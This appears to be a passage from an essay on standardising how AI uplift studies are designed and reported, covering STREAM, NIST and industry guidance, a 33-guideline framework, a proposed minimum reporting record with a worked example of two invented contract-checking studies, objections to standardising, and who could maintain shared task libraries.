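In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers report their tests for chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria, such as whether a report gives the exact model version, a sample question and a measure of uncertainty. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The criteria apply only to benchmarks, which are standalone evaluations. They cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it fully.

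STREAM also has an appendix with preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that reports explain how researchers chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how much AI training participants had, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also warns that in a laboratory study one participant can contaminate shared equipment and spoil other people's samples, and that participants with AI may forget they can also search the internet. But McCaslin and colleagues did not turn this advice into criteria, so nobody can yet score an uplift study with STREAM.

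In one of their invented examples, a developer registers five warning signs in advance and promises to treat its model as more dangerous if at least three appear. One sign is an uplift for novices of at least 30 percentage points. This is much clearer than "significant uplift", but the rule still needs to specify the task, the novices and what the comparison group may use, because changing any of these could push the result above or below 30 points.

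Government bodies have mostly started with benchmarks too. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions plans for guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that test AI, with ten members including the UK, the US and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) places uplift studies outside its scope, although the UK AI Security Institute has commissioned uplift trials. It refers readers to preliminary suggestions that RAND published in 2025, and leaves open whether the network will cover such studies later.

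The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader requirement, that model evaluations show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network's document notes. These are good aims for an uplift study, but two developers could both claim to meet them while using very different control conditions.

NIST has also tried broader methods. Its pilot (NIST, 2025) combined tests of models, attempts to make them fail, and field tests with human testers. Its August 2026 draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), sets out four stages for building an assessment to suit an organisation's own needs. That flexibility is useful to each organisation, but it won't make results comparable between organisations.

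None of this guidance is yet a formal standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, according to slides from NIST (2026). NIST is trying to speed up that process with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then submits to a standards organisation. The first, which ANSI (2026) reported on in July, offers templates for documenting models and datasets. NIST intends another, on AI testing, to fit with the AI testing standards published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). But its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, leaves specific methods to an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature.

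The AI industry has not written a common standard either. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes how companies' methods differ with their resources, the abilities they expect a model to have, and their release plans. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists briefs on subjects from AI agents to testing in several languages, but no title about uplift studies.

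### The 33 guidelines

The May 2026 framework is the main attempt to write rules for uplift studies in every field. Its 33 guidelines put five principles into practice. Four are the kinds of validity described at the start, and the fifth is transparency, which means that other people can see and check what the researchers did.

Before a trial, researchers should choose one main outcome, register their plan publicly, and write down how they expect AI to help and what could go wrong. They should measure participants' skill and AI literacy before assigning them to groups, then balance the groups on both. During the trial, they should track who actually uses AI and follow rules set in advance for when to pause. Afterwards, they should publish the effect in its original units and in standard deviations, and report all exclusions and any harms, such as lost skill. They should also disclose support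 from companies whose products they tested, including free use of a model.

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and some of it would have caught problems in the studies described above. For instance, the framework's suggested minimum for agreement between graders is about 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When people rated theory of mind in chat messages, the reliability of a single rater was 0.13.

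A few of the framework's guidelines are more debatable. For example, it recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group, to isolate what the AI adds. But a firm deciding whether to replace its current software with an AI product will get the new interface as well, so it should compare the two products as they are.

The framework also sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance, 0.005 instead of 0.05, for new claims about what AI causes. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 80% power, and AI has a real effect in 20 of them. At the 0.05 threshold, about 16 of the real effects will be significant, but so will about 4 results from the other 80 trials, so about a fifth of the positive findings will be false. At 0.005, with samples large enough to keep the same power, only about one in 40 will be false.

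The stricter threshold requires larger samples. When researchers have no better estimate, the framework recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the stricter threshold takes roughly 330 to 590 people in total, while the median study in RAND's interviews had 110. The framework allows a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier trials and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but few teams can afford trials that large.

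The threshold makes most sense for claims that a product raises productivity, because a false claim may lead a company to spend a lot of money. METR's finding that developers took 19% longer with AI has a p-value of about 0.03, judging from its interval, so it would count only as suggestive evidence under the framework. That seems about right, given how much the later results differed. The threshold makes less sense for warnings that a model helps people build weapons, because missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. A common standard should therefore require the exact p-value and the interval, and leave the threshold to whoever makes the decision. The framework itself recommends treating p-values as a matter of degree, which fits poorly with a fixed cut-off.

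Its most useful part may be a template for stating a result in one sentence. The sentence has to include the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison, the period, and where the result may not apply. The Active Site trial would read roughly as follows:

> In an eight-week study of 153 novices, those with access to AI models from mid-2025 completed three core laboratory tasks at 0.79 times the rate of those with internet access alone (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Trained scientists and newer models need separate studies.

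It would be hard to read this as proof that AI doesn't help novices. The template also costs nothing to use.

The framework grades transparency at four levels: researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify what they shared, or have other teams repeat the work. The framework cites a large social science project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to the original number. If uplift studies are similar, a safety rule shouldn't depend on whether a single estimate is 1.9 or 2.1.

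Surprisingly, none of the 33 guidelines requires a score for the AI alone, so a team could follow all of them without measuring complementarity. Tests of people's skill after the AI is removed appear only indirectly, in a list of possible harms.

According to the framework itself, nobody has piloted it or checked whether following it improves research. Its guidelines are meant to be adopted together because they depend on each other. For example, registering a plan gives little protection if researchers can still leave out results they don't like. This is a good argument about designing a trustworthy study, but it applies less to reporting, because a team that didn't register its plan can say so in one sentence and readers can take that into account.

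### Remedies from people who run the trials

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed focused more on what research teams could share. They proposed libraries of standard tasks, built by many organisations so that none had to pay for the whole collection. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, how much they could learn about the real world from its task. This would make it harder for a developer to call the task unrealistic only after seeing an unwelcome result.

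A library has to fix some things and leave others open. For automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always marking answers the same way, but letting testers vary the prompts if they want to measure the best a model can do. The same division would work for tests of people using AI. A library could fix the tasks and the marking scheme, and let participants use the AI however they like.

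The interviewees also wanted agreed control conditions for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. The control for academic research might be a bundle of tools containing a search engine with its AI summaries switched off, library databases and ordinary statistics software. Researchers could name the bundle instead of inventing a new comparison each time. Each bundle would need a date, because its software will change. Researchers should also state which tool or way of working the AI replaces, since readers often want to know this.

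Fixed model versions depend on developers, who would have to keep a version unchanged for the length of a study, give every version its own label, and perhaps let approved researchers use a version after it leaves the market. The label should cover the whole system, including its standing instructions and safety filters, because a change to any of these can alter the results.

Another proposal was to make better use of product launches. Companies often introduce a new tool in stages because they can't give it to everybody at once. If something unrelated to people's skill decides who gets it first, researchers can compare early users with those still waiting. This avoids the main difficulty in METR's second trial, which was that people had to give up a tool they already relied on. But the comparison covers the first weeks with one new tool, so it can't show what AI adds for people who have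 used it for years.

Finally, researchers could pilot a task with AI agents to find confusing instructions or loopholes before they start paying human participants. This seems safe because the agents' mistakes won't affect the final result.

### A minimum record

Most of these remedies need several organisations to cooperate, which could take years. In the meantime, every team could publish the same basic facts about its own study. The list below has one entry for each choice that changed the results in earlier studies.

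| Entry | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | What the study measured, with and without AI, and how the headline figure follows | Readers take "50% faster" for "50% less time" |
| People | Who took part, how researchers found them, their skill and AI literacy | A gain among beginners passes for a gain among experts |
| Tasks | Who chose them, and how many they dropped and why | One unusual case turns a gain into a loss |
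| Control condition | Everything the comparison group could use | A gain over old tools looks like a gain over current ones |
| AI system | Exact model version, dates, settings, tools and safeguards | An unnoticed update changes the result |
| Time and cost | Time limit, human time, waiting time, price of the AI | Checking and correction disappear from the total |
| Quality | The standard, who judged it, and whether they knew who had AI | Persuasive wrong answers count as good work |
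| Three scores | Person alone, AI alone and team, or why one is missing | Nobody can tell whether the team beat the AI |
| Uncertainty | Sample size, spread of scores and 95% interval | A lucky result looks firm |
| Departures from the plan | Where the plan is, what changed, who dropped out or broke the rules | Missing people or tasks distort the average |
| Skill without AI | Results of a later test, and how much later | Better practice scores hide slower learning |

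Every study should report the first ten entries, whether it is a firm's test of an assistant on its sales staff or a trial of hazardous laboratory work. Some entries will be short. A team without a registered plan can write "none", and a team running a laboratory trial can explain that it has no score for the AI alone because a chatbot can't handle test tubes. Readers can still learn from these entries which conclusions they can't draw.

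The last entry is necessary when people are supposed to be learning, may have to work without AI, or have to check its output. It would waste money in a trial of, for example, faster invoicing by staff who will always have the tool.

Other fields need their own additions. Software studies should follow the code for a few months and count repairs. Studies in which people choose their own tasks need to estimate value uplift, and studies inside firms need to count the time colleagues spend reviewing the work. Where success is rare, researchers should report how many people passed each stage. Clinical trials can keep using CONSORT-AI and add the score for the AI alone.

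Some of these additions exist already. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, which researchers in that field agreed on by consensus. For measuring people's scores without AI, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* provides a checklist and applies it to 115 existing comparisons between people and AI. It concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference reliably. This is a problem for measuring uplift too, because an error in the score without AI also makes the measured gain wrong.

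### Two claims of "30% uplift"

Suppose a law firm and an AI company each announce that an AI assistant gives "30% uplift" in checking contracts. Both studies are invented, and both are reasonably good. Their records might look like this:

| Entry | Law firm | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Time per contract falls from 100 to 70 minutes | Share of errors found rises from 40% to 52% |
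| People | 60 experienced lawyers who use AI daily | 400 law students, mostly new to AI |
| Tasks | 1,200 of the firm's own contracts, assigned at random | Ten contracts with errors that outside lawyers planted |
| Control condition | The firm's usual software, without AI | Internet search without AI summaries |
| AI system | Fixed version, connected to the firm's files | A different fixed version, in a plain chat window |
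| Time and cost | No time limit; $120 an hour for lawyers, $5 of AI per contract | One hour per student; cost of AI not recorded |
| Quality | Blind senior lawyer corrects all work to one standard; total includes this time | Errors found; false alarms not counted |
| Person, AI, team | 100 minutes, not tested, 70 minutes | 40%, 58%, 52% |
| Uncertainty | 22% to 37% less time; standard deviation 40 minutes | Gain of 8 to 16 points; standard deviation 20 points |
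| Departures from the plan | Five lawyers left because they would not work without AI | 10% of the comparison group used AI |
| Skill without AI | Not tested | A week later: 41% after using AI, 45% without it |

"30%" means something different in each headline. The law firm means 30% less time. The AI company means that students found 1.3 times as many errors, which is a gain of 12 percentage points.

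Within each study, readers can use the record to convert the figure into others. The law firm's lawyers take 30% less time, so they work 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as fast, and the firm could also have reported that they check 43% more contracts per hour. Each contract takes half an hour less, which is worth $60, so the firm saves $55 per contract after paying $5 for the AI.

The AI company's students missed 48% of errors in the AI group and 60% in the comparison group, a fifth fewer. This 12-point gain slightly understates the effect of using AI, because some of the comparison group used it too. If everyone in the AI group used it, the estimated effect is 12 / 0.90 = 13.3 points. The record also includes the score of the AI alone, which was 6 points higher than that of students with AI. Readers can't make that comparison from the law firm's record.

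No formula converts the minutes the law firm measured into the errors the AI company counted. The AI company could produce a more comparable figure if it had logged when students found each error. It could then work out how long the students with AI took to find the 40% of errors that the others found in an hour. If they took 40 minutes, they reached the same standard 60 / 40 = 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.43 times for the lawyers.

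Both studies would now have a speed-up, but these figures still wouldn't show which assistant is better. The lawyers were experienced, unlike the students. The law firm's AI could read the firm's files, and the contracts and the help available without AI also differed. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 1.43 and 1.5, or hide a much larger gap between the assistants.

Dividing each gain by its standard deviation doesn't solve the problem either. This gives 30 / 40 = 0.75 for the law firm and 12 / 20 = 0.6 for the AI company, which seems to put the law firm ahead. But the firm's standard deviation depends partly on how much its contracts vary in length. If the firm had chosen contracts of similar length, the standard deviation might have been 20 minutes, which would make the effect 1.5 even though the AI saved the same 30 minutes.

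To compare the assistants, researchers would have to test both with similar people, the same contracts and the same control condition. A shared library would make that much easier. Until then, each result is useful to a different reader. Another firm with experienced lawyers could use the 30% time saving as a rough estimate, though perhaps a low one, since the lawyers who left may have been those AI helped most. The last row is more relevant to a law school. Students who had used AI scored 4 points lower a week later, but the margin of error is also about 4 points, so the true loss could be close to zero.

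### Objections to standardising

Some researchers may think it is too early for a standard. In July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus. The field has learned a lot since then, but the tools have also changed. A rule written for people chatting with a model may not fit someone who supervises ten agents at once. For example, a 2024 standard that defined "time on task" as the time from start to finish would now leave out the other work people do while an agent runs.

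This is a good reason not to fix one control condition, threshold or kind of trial for everybody, but a weak reason not to report what happened. A record that separates human time from waiting time works for both chatbots and agents, and its maintainers can add entries later. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" for this reason. The framework points to the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, which a committee proposed for scientific journals in 2015 and substantially revised in 2025, after thousands of journals had used them.

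Waiting to write a standard also has drawbacks. If a team doesn't record which model version it used, nobody may be able to find out two years later. Governments are also already acting. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in California and New York call for public reporting on safety evaluations.

A more worrying objection is that standards encourage people to measure whatever is easy. Paskov and colleagues warn that task libraries could lead researchers to agree on what is measurable instead of what matters. The international network sees a similar danger in automated marking, which favours abilities that a program can score. For example, a library of contract checks would probably contain many planted errors and few negotiations with a difficult client, so developers would improve their models at finding planted errors.

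This objection applies much more to shared tasks than to the record. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people mark a sample of the work that a program has already marked, as the network recommends, and by testing some tasks from participants' own jobs alongside the standard ones. If AI helps a great deal with the library's tasks but hardly at all with real work, the library needs new tasks. This check requires continued funding for the realistic trials, which are the expensive part.

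It is fair to object that following all 33 guidelines takes too much time and money. The framework acknowledges that some teams will struggle, and proposes templates, training and sample-size calculators to help. The minimum record takes much less work because researchers already know most of what goes in it. Running the AI alone on ten contracts might cost a few dollars, plus the marking. A later test of unaided skill costs more because participants have to come back. A day spent filling in the record would add little to the cost of a trial like Active Site's, at about $12,400 per participant.

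Companies may also object that the record would reveal trade secrets. The record doesn't require a model's weights or training data, and a firm could describe its tasks without publishing its clients' contracts. An unreleased model could appear under a code name, provided the developer later says which product it became. One interviewee noted that a contract can guarantee outside researchers the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that getting such terms may depend on the researchers' bargaining power with the developer.

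Selective publication is harder to prevent. A company that runs five trials could publish a complete record of only the best one. Registering each trial before it starts would help, because outsiders could then see that four results were missing. They still wouldn't know those results, and a company could fail to register a trial. A regulator that relies on uplift studies should therefore require registration as well as the record.

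Security is the best reason for keeping some details private. A study of biological weapons could help an attacker if it listed the steps at which novices failed and the advice that got them through. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add its own statement to the report. One of the RAND interviewees proposed advisory boards of scientists and security experts to decide who may see which details.

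With this arrangement, the public has to trust the independent body, much as it had to trust METR's judgement of Anthropic's removed evidence. But few entries in the record are dangerous. An attacker would learn very little from the number of participants, the length of the study, the control condition or the width of the interval. With these details, other readers can see whether a claim that "the model gave no significant uplift" came from 10 people or 1,000.

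### Who could keep the tasks and repeat the measurements

No single organisation has a good reason to pay for all of this. A developer gains little from testing its rivals' models, and a university can't easily keep a team together for the years that repeated trials would take. Paskov and colleagues therefore argue for public and philanthropic money, especially for studies that cover several developers' models and for shared infrastructure.

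Several organisations could divide the work. NIST or the international network would be well suited to take on the minimum record, because both already write guidance on evaluation and have left room for further types. NIST could also turn the record into a zero draft and pass it to a standards organisation. The Frontier Model Forum could get its members to agree on version labels and on how long to keep old models available. It would be a poor choice to run the trials, because its members sell the models.

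Government institutes are better placed to hold the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on "blind" datasets. A similar set of tasks for human-AI teams would be harder to protect, because participants have to see the tasks, and when they type them into a chatbot, the text goes to the developer. The institute would need the developer to agree not to keep those conversations or train on them, and would still have to replace some tasks in every round.

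Universities and non-profit groups could run the trials, preferably with two or more teams using the same tasks so that they can check each other's results. How often the trials are repeated should depend on the decision the results will inform. For large laboratory trials, twice a year might be enough, as the METR author proposed. For office work, where the stakes are lower and tasks take minutes, a smaller trial could follow each major model release. Each round should include an older model on at least some of the tasks, and occasionally a group without AI.
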